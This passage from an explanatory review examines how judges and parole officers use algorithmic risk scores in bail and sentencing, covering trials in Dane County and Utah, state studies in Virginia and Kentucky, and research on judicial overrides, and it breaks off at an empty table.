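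Selective labels are a problem here too, and may make the PSA look weaker than it is. The people with high scores who were released may have been the safer ones, either because commissioners had reasons to trust them or because they had the money and family support to pay bail. A fair test would require data on how everyone with a high score behaves after release. But most defendants were released, so this selection probably can't explain all of the flatness.

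The second explanation is that bail itself has little effect on defendants' behavior. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave with a signature bond but not with, say, a low cash bail. The rest would behave the same either way.

The likely effect on crime is then easy to work out. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, the score led to cash bail for an extra 13 in every 100. If these people are typical, bail deters about 5% of them:

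13% × 5% = 0.65%

So even among the people whose treatment changed a lot, new crime would fall by only about 0.65 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need about 75,000 people with a score of 5 in each half of the trial, but the whole trial had only a few thousand first arrests.

The defendants whose bail decisions changed may not be typical. If bail deterred 20% of them, new crime among high-scoring defendants would fall by 2.6 percentage points, and about 4,600 people in each half would be enough to detect the drop, which is still probably more than the trial had. Commissioners with the score also became more lenient with low-scoring defendants, which would offset some of the effect on overall crime.

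I find the second explanation more convincing, since it would hold even if the PSA predicted well. A better score might help if the problem is that the PSA is a weak predictor, but if bail rarely changes behaviour, no score can prevent much crime by improving bail decisions, however accurate or transparent it is. The main remaining benefit would be less unnecessary bail and jail, and the trial found no reduction in jail time.

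Low deterrence also complicates the earlier measure of accuracy. That measure counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if they would also commit it on cash bail and so bail would not prevent it. *Triage Score*, by several of the same researchers, proposes comparing what each person would do under both decisions. Some people would not offend under either decision, some would offend under both, some would offend only without bail, and some would offend only with it. Imai and colleagues note that the last group could exist because the financial strain of paying bail could push someone into crime. An ordinary risk score doesn't distinguish people whom bail would stop from those it would not.

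### Why the trial can't isolate transparency

In the trial, commissioners received either a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the details behind them, or no printout. No group saw a score without those details, so the trial measures the effect of providing this transparent score, not the effect of its transparency. Commissioners may have looked only at the recommendation, in which case a score with hidden workings would have done just as well. Alternatively, a score with hidden workings might have made their decisions worse, and transparency prevented this. The results are compatible with both explanations.

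A direct test of openness would need a third group of cases, in which commissioners saw the scores and the recommendation but not the inputs or events behind them. It would need nearly 8,000 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change of 2 percentage points in the rate of agreement.

The scores may also have affected decisions in the cases without them, because the same commissioners handled both halves of the trial. They may have learned from the printouts what kind of defendant gets a high score and used this in the other cases, as participants in Green and Chen's bail experiment seem to have done. The PSA's points are also public, so a commissioner who had a defendant's criminal record could estimate the score without the printout. Either would make the score's effect look smaller than it is. Imai and colleagues checked whether the printout in one case affected decisions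 in others and found evidence that it did not, though a slow change in habits across all cases would be hard to detect.

### Trials in Iowa and Utah

The Access to Justice Lab has run similar trials elsewhere, including two that began in 2018 in Polk County and Linn County, Iowa. Griffin, Greiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment*, reported early figures that December because the PSA's funder had asked for them. They found no credible evidence that the score had raised or lowered jailing, missed court dates or crime. They warned against relying on these figures, since many cases were unfinished and those that had ended quickly were probably the simpler ones. They urged officials to let the trials finish, but the lab does not appear to have published final results from Iowa.

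The Utah trial is more informative. *Triage Score* reports data on 9,855 first arrests in four counties. The judges decided from paper files without a hearing, so they heard no lawyers' arguments and never saw the defendant. They were also much harsher than the PSA recommended, whereas Dane County's commissioners were milder.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 18.3% | 23.6% |
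| Decision differs from the recommendation | 57.7% | 51.7% |
| New arrest or citation within two years | About 16.3% | About 17.1% |

(The last row is an average calculated from the paper's figures for each combination of decision and recommendation.)

In Utah, the score raised judges' agreement with the recommendations by 6 points, almost the same as in Dane County. But the Utah judges had been harsher than the recommendations, so closer agreement meant more releases. The difference in new arrests could easily be due to chance, with a plausible range from 0.6 points lower to 2.3 points higher.

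These changes are consistent with Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Still, the Utah result is more encouraging than Dane County's. Judges there released about five more people in every hundred without bail, and any increase in crime was too small to detect. People who think courts use cash bail too often would probably call that an improvement, even if the judges became no better at telling who was dangerous.

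## What changed when whole states adopted risk scores?

Judges in Virginia and Kentucky changed some of their decisions after the states adopted risk scores, but neither state had the lasting fall in incarceration that lawmakers wanted, or any detectable fall in crime. Kentucky judges became noticeably more lenient when the state added a recommendation to a score they already had, so much of the effect did not come from new information.

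Unlike Dane County, these states did not give the score to a random half of cases, so researchers have had to find comparison groups in other ways. Their studies require more assumptions than a trial does, but they cover far more cases and follow judges for longer.

### Just above and just below Virginia's cutoff

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, it also set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Its sentencing commission built a risk score to select these offenders, and courts across the state began using it in July 2002. The score applied to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison.

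The score is a transparent points table, much like the PSA. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in a worksheet, on which being under 30 adds 13 points and having five or more earlier incarcerations adds nine. If the total is below a cutoff, the judge sees "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" ticked on the cover sheet. This alternative, called diversion, means probation instead of jail, or probation or a short jail sentence instead of prison. Judges can turn the pages to find the exact score, but they aren't told how likely a person with that score is to reoffend.

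Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, conclude that judges did respond to the score. Part of their evidence comes from regression discontinuity, which here compares people one point below the cutoff with people one point above it. The two groups are nearly the same, except that only those below the cutoff get a ticked box. If sentences jump at exactly that point, the box is the likely cause. The comparison would fail if officials manipulated the points to get certain people under the cutoff, but age, race, criminal history and the recommended sentence showed no jump there.

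Sentences did jump. In the 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report that people just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than people just below it, and that their sentences were about 23% longer. Even so, judges diverted only 44% of the people whom the score recommended for diversion. (Prosecutors share the responsibility, because they negotiate many of the sentences that judges approve.)

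### Effects on incarceration and reoffending

A jump at the cutoff shows that judges noticed the box, but not whether the whole policy put fewer people in jail. For that, Stevenson and Doleac used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among people who were eligible for the score with the change among people who were not:

effect = (eligible after − eligible before) − (ineligible after − ineligible before)

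The second bracket removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general trend towards harsher sentences. The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the score. They had moved in parallel before 2002, which makes this plausible.

The table gives the estimates from the published article's *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023), which cover 64,675 cases from the two years before adoption and the two years after. The intervals are calculated from the standard errors.

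| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +1.0 points | −0.7 to 2.7 |
| Length of sentence | +4% | 0 to 9% |
| New felony conviction within three years | +0.8 points | −0.3 to 1.9 |

None of these three effects is statistically significant, and all are in the wrong direction for a policy meant to reduce incarceration. The working paper reported a small but significant rise in new convictions, but that rise is not significant in the later analysis.

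Incarceration did not fall because judges responded to an empty box as well as a ticked one. Sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, but about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest, although the policy gave judges no new reason to be harsher with anyone. This may explain why other research on the same courts sounds more positive. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions in which low-risk people received markedly less jail time. Both results can be true if other people received more. (The "AI" in that headline is the points table.)

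Virginia's separate risk score for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentence. But after the state adopted it, the share of people convicted of rape who were incarcerated fell by 5 percentage points, and their sentences became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score if the person reoffended. Several judges told them this in interviews, and the evidence from Kentucky, below, also supports this explanation.

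### Why moving jail time around did not reduce crime

If judges gave longer sentences to riskier people and shorter ones to safer people, reoffending should have fallen a little, even with the same number of people in jail. One possible reason it didn't is that jail made the riskier people more likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of this near the cutoff, where people with high scores were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven years. Another possible reason is that judges were lenient with many young defendants despite their high scores.

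The score was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Stevenson and Doleac's complex machine-learning model, which used many more inputs, reached only 0.59. Virginia therefore lost almost no accuracy by using a table that anyone can add up, but no available method could have given judges much information about risk. Part of the reason is that everyone in the group had committed a similar kind of offence, so fewer pairs of people differed obviously in risk.

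A rough calculation shows that the expected benefit was small. Among people on the margin of a prison sentence, the risk of a new felony charge was about 13 points higher in the top third of scores than in the bottom third. Suppose the score led judges to jail a high-risk person instead of a low-risk one in five of every 100 cases. That would prevent new charges against about 0.65 people per 100 (5 × 13%). The standard error of the estimate for new charges is 0.8 points, so a benefit of that size would be too small to detect. The Virginia data rule out the large gains that some simulations had predicted, but they don't rule out a small gain.

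### Fading use, and what strict adherence would have done

Judges paid most attention to Virginia's score when it was new. Stevenson and Doleac repeated the cutoff comparison for each later pair of years and found that the jump in sentences had already shrunk by the second pair. In most later periods, they could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-scoring people whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Early training may have kept the score in judges' minds at first, or judges may have tried it and found it unhelpful. The estimates above therefore come from the period when the score had the most influence.

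The averages also hide large differences between judges. The strictest diverted around 20% of low-scoring people and the most lenient almost 70%. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan found that use of the score in Virginia varied widely and that judges disagreed about whether it belonged in sentencing at all.

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if every judge had followed the recommendations. They ran several versions because a recommendation of diversion doesn't specify the sentence. They also varied how they treated people above the cutoff, who either kept their actual sentence or received the average sentence for people with the same score and recommended sentence.

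| People below the cutoff get | People above it get | Change in incarceration | Change in sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jail or prison | Their actual sentence | −19 points | −40% |
| 12 months in jail if the guidelines said prison, otherwise no jail | Their actual sentence | −7 points | −12% |
| 12 months in jail if the guidelines said prison, otherwise no jail | The average sentence | +5 points | −20% |
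| No jail or prison | The average sentence | −7 points | −51% |

(The increase in the third row is probably an artefact. An average sentence is above zero if anyone in the group went to jail, so it turns some people's probation into a short stay.)

Strict adherence would therefore have shortened sentences considerably, which real judges did not do. It would also have raised the incarceration of people under 23 by 8 to 16 points relative to older people, compared with about 4 points in reality. Stevenson and Doleac count this as a drawback of strict adherence. In the first row, though, nobody gets a longer sentence than the judge actually gave, so young people do worse there only in that older people benefit more. The simulations also leave out crime, since nobody knows what people in jail would have done outside, so they can't show whether strict adherence would have made the public safer.

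### Kentucky's bail law

Kentucky has had some kind of algorithm for bail since the 1970s, but judges did not use it consistently. A law that took effect in June 2011 required them to consider a risk score in every case. It also made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, though judges could override this by giving a reason.

Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). The overall release rate rose much less. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants at 63% before the law and 67% after it. Full compliance would have released all of them, a rise of 37 points. The overall rate probably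 rose by only 4 points because many of the people who no longer had to post bail would have managed to pay it anyway.

Within a couple of years the release rate was lower than before the law, and by early 2016 more than half of the increase in release without bail had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". She also reports that missed court dates and crime before trial rose along with releases, as one would expect if judges released more people without getting better at choosing them.

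Before-and-after comparisons like this one can mislead because other things may change at the same time. The same Kentucky law ran to about 150 pages, and it told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. If fewer low-risk people arrived at the jail, the release rate could fall even if judges treated each kind of defendant as before. This makes the small net rise in release, and perhaps part of the later decline, hard to interpret.

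Kentucky's judges also differed widely in how often they followed the default of releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Some did so for more than 70% of these defendants, and others almost never did. The median judge did so for 37%, overriding the default about two-thirds of the time. Stevenson and Doleac blame incentives. Kentucky elects its judges, and voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but rarely notice a harmless person in jail. They contrast this with New Jersey, where judges are appointed by governors who supported a broad bail reform that included a risk score, and where jail populations fell sharply after the reform. This comparison can't prove that incentives explain the difference, because it covers only two states and New Jersey's reform changed much more than the use of a score.

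### Adding a recommendation to a score judges already had

Most places introduce a risk score and a recommendation together, so it's hard to tell which of them changes decisions. Kentucky added the recommendation later, and Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses this to separate their effects. From March 2011 to June 2013, the state calculated risk with the same 24-point checklist. A court officer phoned the judge, described the case and could mention whether the defendant's risk level was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). The judge then decided in a few minutes. From June 2011, low and moderate levels also came with a recommendation not to require money bail, while high levels came with no recommendation.

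The recommendation was far more lenient than existing practice. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. To match that rate, the state would have had to set the cutoff at about 4 points instead of 14.

Albright compares two theories of why a recommendation might matter. Let p be the judge's estimate of the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested if released without bail. Let B be the blame the judge would suffer if that happened, and D the expected cost to the judge of demanding money from someone who may then have to stay in jail. As with the earlier threshold for jailing someone, a judge who wants to minimise these costs demands money if

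p > D/B

The recommendation told a judge who already knew that the defendant was at moderate risk nothing new about p, because it was based on that same risk level. If recommendations work only by informing judges, this one should have had no effect. But it could reduce B, because a judge whose decision goes wrong can say that the legislature advised it. Suppose D is 2 and B is 10, so the judge demands money when the risk is above 20%. If the recommendation halves the blame to 5, the threshold rises to 40%, and a defendant with a 30% risk now goes free without paying, even though the judge's opinion of the defendant hasn't changed.

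After June 2011, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk ones, from a base of 31%. This increase overstates the recommendation's effect, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, and some may have been hearing it for the first time.

To correct for this, Albright looked at cases near 14 points, where the level changes from moderate to high. The jump in lenient decisions at that cutoff was 12.7 points after the law and 6.5 points before it. Let R be the effect of the recommendation, L the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", F the effect of a difference in felony records that also appears at the cutoff, and ω the share of cases in which judges were already using the levels. Then

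- after the law: R + L + F = 12.7
- before the law: ωL + F = 6.5
- difference: R + (1 − ω)L = 6.2

People on both sides of the cutoff between low and moderate got the same recommendation, so the jump there can be used to estimate ω. It was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases (ω = 7.9/9.9). If F is not negative, L is at most 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points, which puts R between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges had been lenient in 16% of cases at a score of 14, so in marginal cases the recommendation led to lenient decisions for about five or six more people in every hundred, an increase of 30 to 40%.

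A simpler check produced a similar result. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanor charge and had no risk factors, so any judge could see without a score that they were low risk. The rate of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%.

The exact bounds are less certain than they look, because the data cover less than three months before the law and the calculation treats the 80% as if it were known precisely. It seems clear that the recommendation had an effect beyond that of the information in the score. It is less clear that this happened because the recommendation protected judges from blame, since the design can't separate that explanation from others. Judges now had to give a reason for disagreeing, which takes a little effort, and some may have felt that they should do what the legislature asked. Albright describes the results as consistent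 with reduced liability, which seems to be as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

This matters for transparency because an open formula can help a judge only with estimating p. If much of a score's influence comes through B, a black box with the same official backing might do nearly as well. Even a judge who can see that a high score is wrong may hesitate to depart from a harsh recommendation, because the blame would then be the judge's alone.

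### Pennsylvania judges who ignored the score

A score can also fail because judges hardly use it. Dasha Pruss, in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk instrument for sentencing. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it and described it as useless or a waste of time.

Pruss argues that this is explained by how the courts and the state's sentencing commission work, not by distrust of algorithms. After years of public opposition, the commission had reduced the instrument to little more than a suggestion that judges seek further information about certain defendants. That information usually comes from a probation officer's pre-sentence report, and each county has its own habits about when to order one. The suggestion adds nothing where judges order reports anyway, and judges who rarely order them can easily disregard it.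 The commission had also done a poor job of telling judges about the instrument.

Interviews with so few people can't show how often judges across the state used the instrument, or whether it changed any sentences. But they do suggest that some judges never read the scores, which court data would miss. The Virginia records don't distinguish a judge who studied a score and rejected it from one who never looked at it. If Pennsylvania is typical, some of the disappointing results elsewhere may be weak evidence of how well judges reason with a score.

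### Pooling the field studies

A systematic review by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) found more favorable results than the state studies did. It pooled 22 studies of courts and other agencies that adopted risk tools. On average, incarceration and reoffending both became less common, with odds ratios of 0.63 and 0.85 (a ratio below 1 means a decrease).

It is tempting to read 0.63 as a 37% fall in incarceration, but an odds ratio compares odds and not percentages. If p₀ is the rate without the tool and p₁ the rate with it, then

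odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The same ratio therefore implies different changes depending on where one starts.

| Rate without the tool | Rate if the odds ratio is 0.63 | Rate if the odds ratio is 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| 30% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| 80% | 71.6% | 77.3% |

In a group like Virginia's, where about 80% went to jail or prison, an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower that share by roughly 8 percentage points. The measured effect in Virginia was a rise of 1 point, with an interval that excludes any fall larger than 0.7 points.

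An odds ratio also can't show what caused the change. More than half of the 22 studies were at serious risk of bias, and the pooled effects were no longer significant once Viljoen and colleagues removed the weakest studies. Agencies tend to adopt a score when they already want to lock up fewer people, often as part of a larger reform, and a simple before-and-after comparison attributes the whole change to the score. Virginia's difference-in-differences estimate and the Dane County trial have better comparison groups, so they deserve more weight than the pooled average.

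The 2019 review found too little research to judge the effect on racial disparities, and Lawson and colleagues reviewed that question separately in 2024. The state evidence is mixed. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in Virginia's racial gap in sentencing overall, though their 2019 estimates could not exclude a 12% relative increase in sentences for black defendants. Among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the score, black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. In Kentucky, the gap in bail decisions widened after 2011, largely because some regions took up the new rules more than others. Even a uniform points table can affect groups unequally if judges follow it more in some places than in others.

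## Why do judges override a score, and are they right?

In the most careful study so far, most judges who overrode a risk score made worse decisions than they would have by following it, though a small minority made better ones. The study covers bail in one city, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. At sentencing, judges also weigh blame, so an override that looks like a mistake may reflect an aim other than preventing misconduct.

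Judges may override a score because they know useful things that no database holds (U, in the earlier notation), such as that a defendant was in hospital on his court date. Another explanation is that they respond to things that reveal nothing about risk (ε), such as a bad day or a frightening case the week before. Both explanations predict frequent overrides, so researchers have to look at what defendants did afterwards to tell them apart. Even that can mislead, because a judge may agree with the score about who is riskiest but want to release more people, or fewer.

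### Comparing a judge with the score at the same release rate

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided this problem. They studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's score, like the PSA, was a points table. Judges saw two scores from 1 to 6, the facts behind them and a recommendation. All the judges had been trained in the scoring system and could add up the detailed points themselves. The tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of these defendants and detained 12% of those the tool recommended releasing.

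The study compares each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the benchmark is to release the 80% with the lowest scores. Let M be the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again before their case ends. Then

effect of the judge's discretion = M (judge) − M (score, at the same release rate)

The result is zero for a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the score does but prefers a different release rate. Useful private information makes it negative, and noise makes it positive.

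Because of the selective labels problem, court records give M for the judge but not for the score. Here the random assignment of judges helps. Judges worked rotating shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place had no influence over which judge they got, and each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The method has four steps:

1. Take all defendants at or below a certain score. The benchmark would release every one of them, so its M is the share who would misbehave if all of them went free.
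2. For each judge, plot the share of this group whom the judge released against the share of those released who misbehaved.
3. Draw a line through the 62 points and extend it to 100% release. For example, if misconduct were 13% for judges who released 80% of the group and 14% for those who released 90%, the line would reach 15% at full release.
4. Repeat this for other cutoffs, join the results into a curve, and compare each judge with the curve.

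The line only has to be extended a short way, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. It gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% for people the tool recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. A judge who chose at random whom to release would also get a rate of 14.7%, regardless of the share released.

### Nine judges in ten did worse than the score

On average, judges' misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points above the benchmark, with a standard error of 0.5. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the score and 10% did better, and that 69% of all judges did worse than random choice.

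The main reason for this result is visible without extrapolation. Judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%. There was no sign that defendants released by strict judges behaved better than those released by lenient judges, as they should have if the strict judges had been jailing the riskiest people.

These results agree with an influential 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Angelova and colleagues cite as showing that an algorithm can substantially outperform a bail judge working alone. Angelova and colleagues also built a machine-learning model like the one in that study. It lowered misconduct by only 0.4 points more than the city's points table did, so the simpler tool was again almost as accurate.

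The claim that most judges did worse than chance is less secure than the claim that they did worse than the score. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of them. It also has a strange implication. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% misbehaved. If 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved when free, the rate among the people in jail would have been

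(14.7% − 0.83 × 15.9%) / 0.17 ≈ 9%

If these figures are right, judges jailed people who were safer than the ones they released. But an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change the 9% by about six points.

Angelova and colleagues note that the city could have had a lower misconduct rate by releasing everyone. The rate among released people would fall, but the number who misbehave would rise. Out of 1,000 defendants, it would go from about 132 (15.9% of the 830 released) to 147.

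The method also assumes that a defendant would behave the same way whichever judge released him. But judges attach different conditions to release, and some conditions, such as drug treatment or supervision, may prevent misconduct. A judge could then have a low misconduct rate without being better at choosing whom to release.

### What the better judges paid attention to

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the best 10%, so Angelova and colleagues used a looser "high-skill" group for comparisons. It includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the score was below 90%. The reported averages imply that this group handled about a fifth of the cases. Its misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the benchmark, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

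The two groups overrode the recommendation about equally often and treated the facts in the score in almost the same way. For example, both were harsher than the score alone would justify towards people on probation or parole. They differed in how they used information outside the score:

- The low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact said much about risk. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or whose file listed an aggravating factor, although both facts did predict misconduct.
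- They were about 10 points more likely to require money bail. The high-skill judges were 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions.
- In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, and less to race.

Money bail probably explains some of the poor results. A judge who sets bail higher than the defendant can pay has in effect jailed him, perhaps without meaning to. The city's printed report did not cover defendants' finances.

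NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) also examines how judges acted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case reveals almost nothing about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. Yet the low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, with the largest drop, about 12 points in the paper's chart, in the second shift. The high-skill judges' rate did not change, though the difference between the groups is just short of statistical significance. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. These results are good evidence for the noise account, because misconduct among released defendants barely changed when judges became stricter.

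Experience, gender, race, party and legal training did not predict which judges did well. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only significant result among several tests, so it may be due to chance.

Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so their skill seems to last. A single rule for all judges would therefore have drawbacks. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Rambachan and others in which strict guidelines do harm when decision-makers differ in ability. But a court would struggle to give more discretion only to its best judges, because it would need many more cases to identify them.

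### Fewer overrides before an election

Judges also consider how a decision will look when they choose whether to follow a score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced partisan elections. Just before an election, judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little.

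This fits the blame explanation from Kentucky. It also means that a fall in overrides doesn't prove that decisions improved. The evidence comes from a single election year, 2017, in which, by Angelova and colleagues' count, 17 judges were up for reelection and 38 were not.

Judges can use scores as cover in ordinary times too. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that judges selectively invoked scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. A judge who cites high scores and ignores low ones will appear in the data to override only lenient recommendations.

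### Leniency towards the young

We can call an override a mistake only if we know what the judge was trying to do. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law sets that goal, because judges may consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether judges appeared to do worse than the score only because they favoured certain kinds of defendants. They repeated the analysis for defendants grouped by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the score.

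Sentencing has several legitimate aims. In one survey, eight in ten judges thought a sentence should reflect both blame for the past crime and the risk of another. These two considerations conflict when the offender is young, because young people reoffend more, but many people think a 20-year-old deserves less blame than a 35-year-old for the same crime. This may be why the Virginia judges whom Stevenson and Doleac studied were more lenient towards young offenders than the score implied.

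To see when leniency is a mistake, add blame to the earlier rule for jailing someone. If b is the value the judge places on punishing this person for this crime, the judge should choose jail when

p × H + b > J

Suppose H is 10 and J is 6. A 35-year-old has a 30% risk and a b of 4, so his total is 0.3 × 10 + 4 = 7. That is more than J, so the judge jails him. A 20-year-old has a 40% risk but a b of 1, so his total is 0.4 × 10 + 1 = 5. That is less than J, so the judge releases him. The judge has made no error, even though the 20-year-old is the riskier of the two.

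Now suppose that b is 3 for the 20-year-old and the judge wrongly believes that his risk is 20%. The total seems to be 5, so the judge again lets him go. With the true risk of 40%, the total would be 7 and the judge would have decided differently, so this time the leniency is a mistake by the judge's own standards. Court records show the same sentence in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to ask judges for their risk estimates separately from their decisions, or see whether leniency decreases once judges learn how strongly youth predicts reoffending.

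An open points table could help judges who want to consider blame as well as risk. It shows how many points come from age, so a judge can decide whether to discount them, which a single number from a black box doesn't allow. But an aim other than predicting risk is not necessarily legitimate. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a legal analysis, treats the Virginia results as evidence that judges considered gender and race as well as age. Few people would defend race as a reason for leniency or harshness.

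### Eight judges think aloud

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) asked eight sitting judges in two states, all from districts that used the PSA, to talk through invented bail cases. For each case, the judges saw the defendant's charge and record, along with the scores and a recommendation, and made a decision. They then saw counterfactual explanations, which listed single changes to the record that would have made the recommendation stricter or milder.

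The explanations changed no decisions. At first the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. Some wanted to know what the new pending charge was, and others couldn't understand how the same man's record could have got both better and worse. Once they understood that nothing about the defendant had changed, they ignored the explanations. The researchers gave the last four judges a live presentation on what the explanations meant and how to use them. Nearly all of them could then explain the idea well, but they still didn't use it.

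Yacoby and colleagues suspect legal training is the reason. Lawyers learn to ask what would have happened if a person had acted differently, such as whether a victim would have escaped injury, but not what would follow if the defendant had a different past. The display was meant to show how sensitive the model was, but the judges read it as information about the defendant. In a real court, a judge who made this mistake might jail someone over a conviction that never happened.

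One judge did see a use for the explanations. If a single fact moved the recommendation by several steps, this judge would want to know why the tool was so sensitive to it. The judge might also use the explanations to decide what to ask about at a hearing, such as why someone missed a court date long ago. This is close to what advocates of transparency hope for, but only one of the eight judges described it, and only as a possibility.

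The judges mostly overrode the PSA for reasons concerning the current charge, about which the score includes little beyond whether it is violent. They looked for a victim, a sexual offence or details of the alleged crime. One considered the PSA "totally, totally not valid for domestic violence cases". Such details may well be useful information that the score lacks, and in the mid-Atlantic city a charge of violence against an adult did predict misconduct. Other objections came from misunderstanding the tool. One judge could not see why a young man with no record had scored 2 out of 6 for new criminal activity. The likely reason is that the published table gives points for youth alone.

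The judges also gave reasons for following the PSA. One accepted recommendations at the extremes and looked harder at the cases in the middle. Another followed the tool for consistency when the difference was small. A third believed that judges had to defer to the PSA so that researchers could evaluate it. One of the researchers, who had attended the training, reports that judges were told the final decision was theirs, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed it. If other judges also concluded that they had to defer, some of the agreement measured in field studies comes from judges following what they thought were instructions.

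Eight judges are too few to estimate how common any of these reactions is, and people often describe their own reasoning inaccurately. Still, all eight were experienced users of the tool, and they all responded to the counterfactuals in the same way. Laypeople in the earlier online experiment, by contrast, had used such explanations to question the model.

### Judges and poorer defendants

A score can also change how a judge reads the other facts of a case. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, gave 340 judges a written case about a man convicted of a drug offence and asked for a sentence of probation, jail or prison. Half of the cases described a casual labourer who had dropped out of school, and the other half a computer technician with a degree. The researchers also varied, at random, whether the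 file included risk information, which was identical for both men. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the probabilities of jail or prison:

| | Without risk information | With risk information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
| More affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |
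| Average of the two | 52.7% | 52.8% | +0.1 points |

The average hardly moved, so a study that looked only at total incarceration would have concluded that the information did nothing.

Skeem and colleagues had not expected this reversal. They suggest that poverty, like youth, lowers blame but raises perceived risk. Without the score, judges seem to have treated the labourer's hard life as a reason for mercy, but with it they seem to have thought more about future crime and counted the same hard life against him. If this is right, the two explanations of an override, a mistaken forecast and a different aim, are not fully separate, because the score can change the judge's aim. Green and Chen similarly found that a score seemed to make laypeople more averse to risk.

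The judges may also have counted the man's poverty twice, if the score already reflected it. Showing them a breakdown of the points might have prevented this, but the experiment did not test that.

The effect is probably smaller in real courts. The researchers chose a borderline case in which judges had a lot of discretion, and a short written summary makes a man's job and schooling stand out more than a full file and a hearing would. The experiment also tested only one type of crime and one level of risk.

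### Overrides by parole officers

Parole officers decide how closely to supervise people after prison, often with a score that recommends a level. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied people released on parole in Georgia from 2013 to 2015. The state's score ran from 1 to 10, with standard supervision up to 5, high supervision from 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. The researchers looked at 8,352 people with scores next to a cutoff. Officers chose a stricter level than recommended for 941 of them and a milder one for 1,254. (The paper's summary table swaps these two counts, but its own averages only work out this way round.)

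| Recommended level | Officer followed it | Officer was stricter | Officer was milder |
|---|---|---|---|
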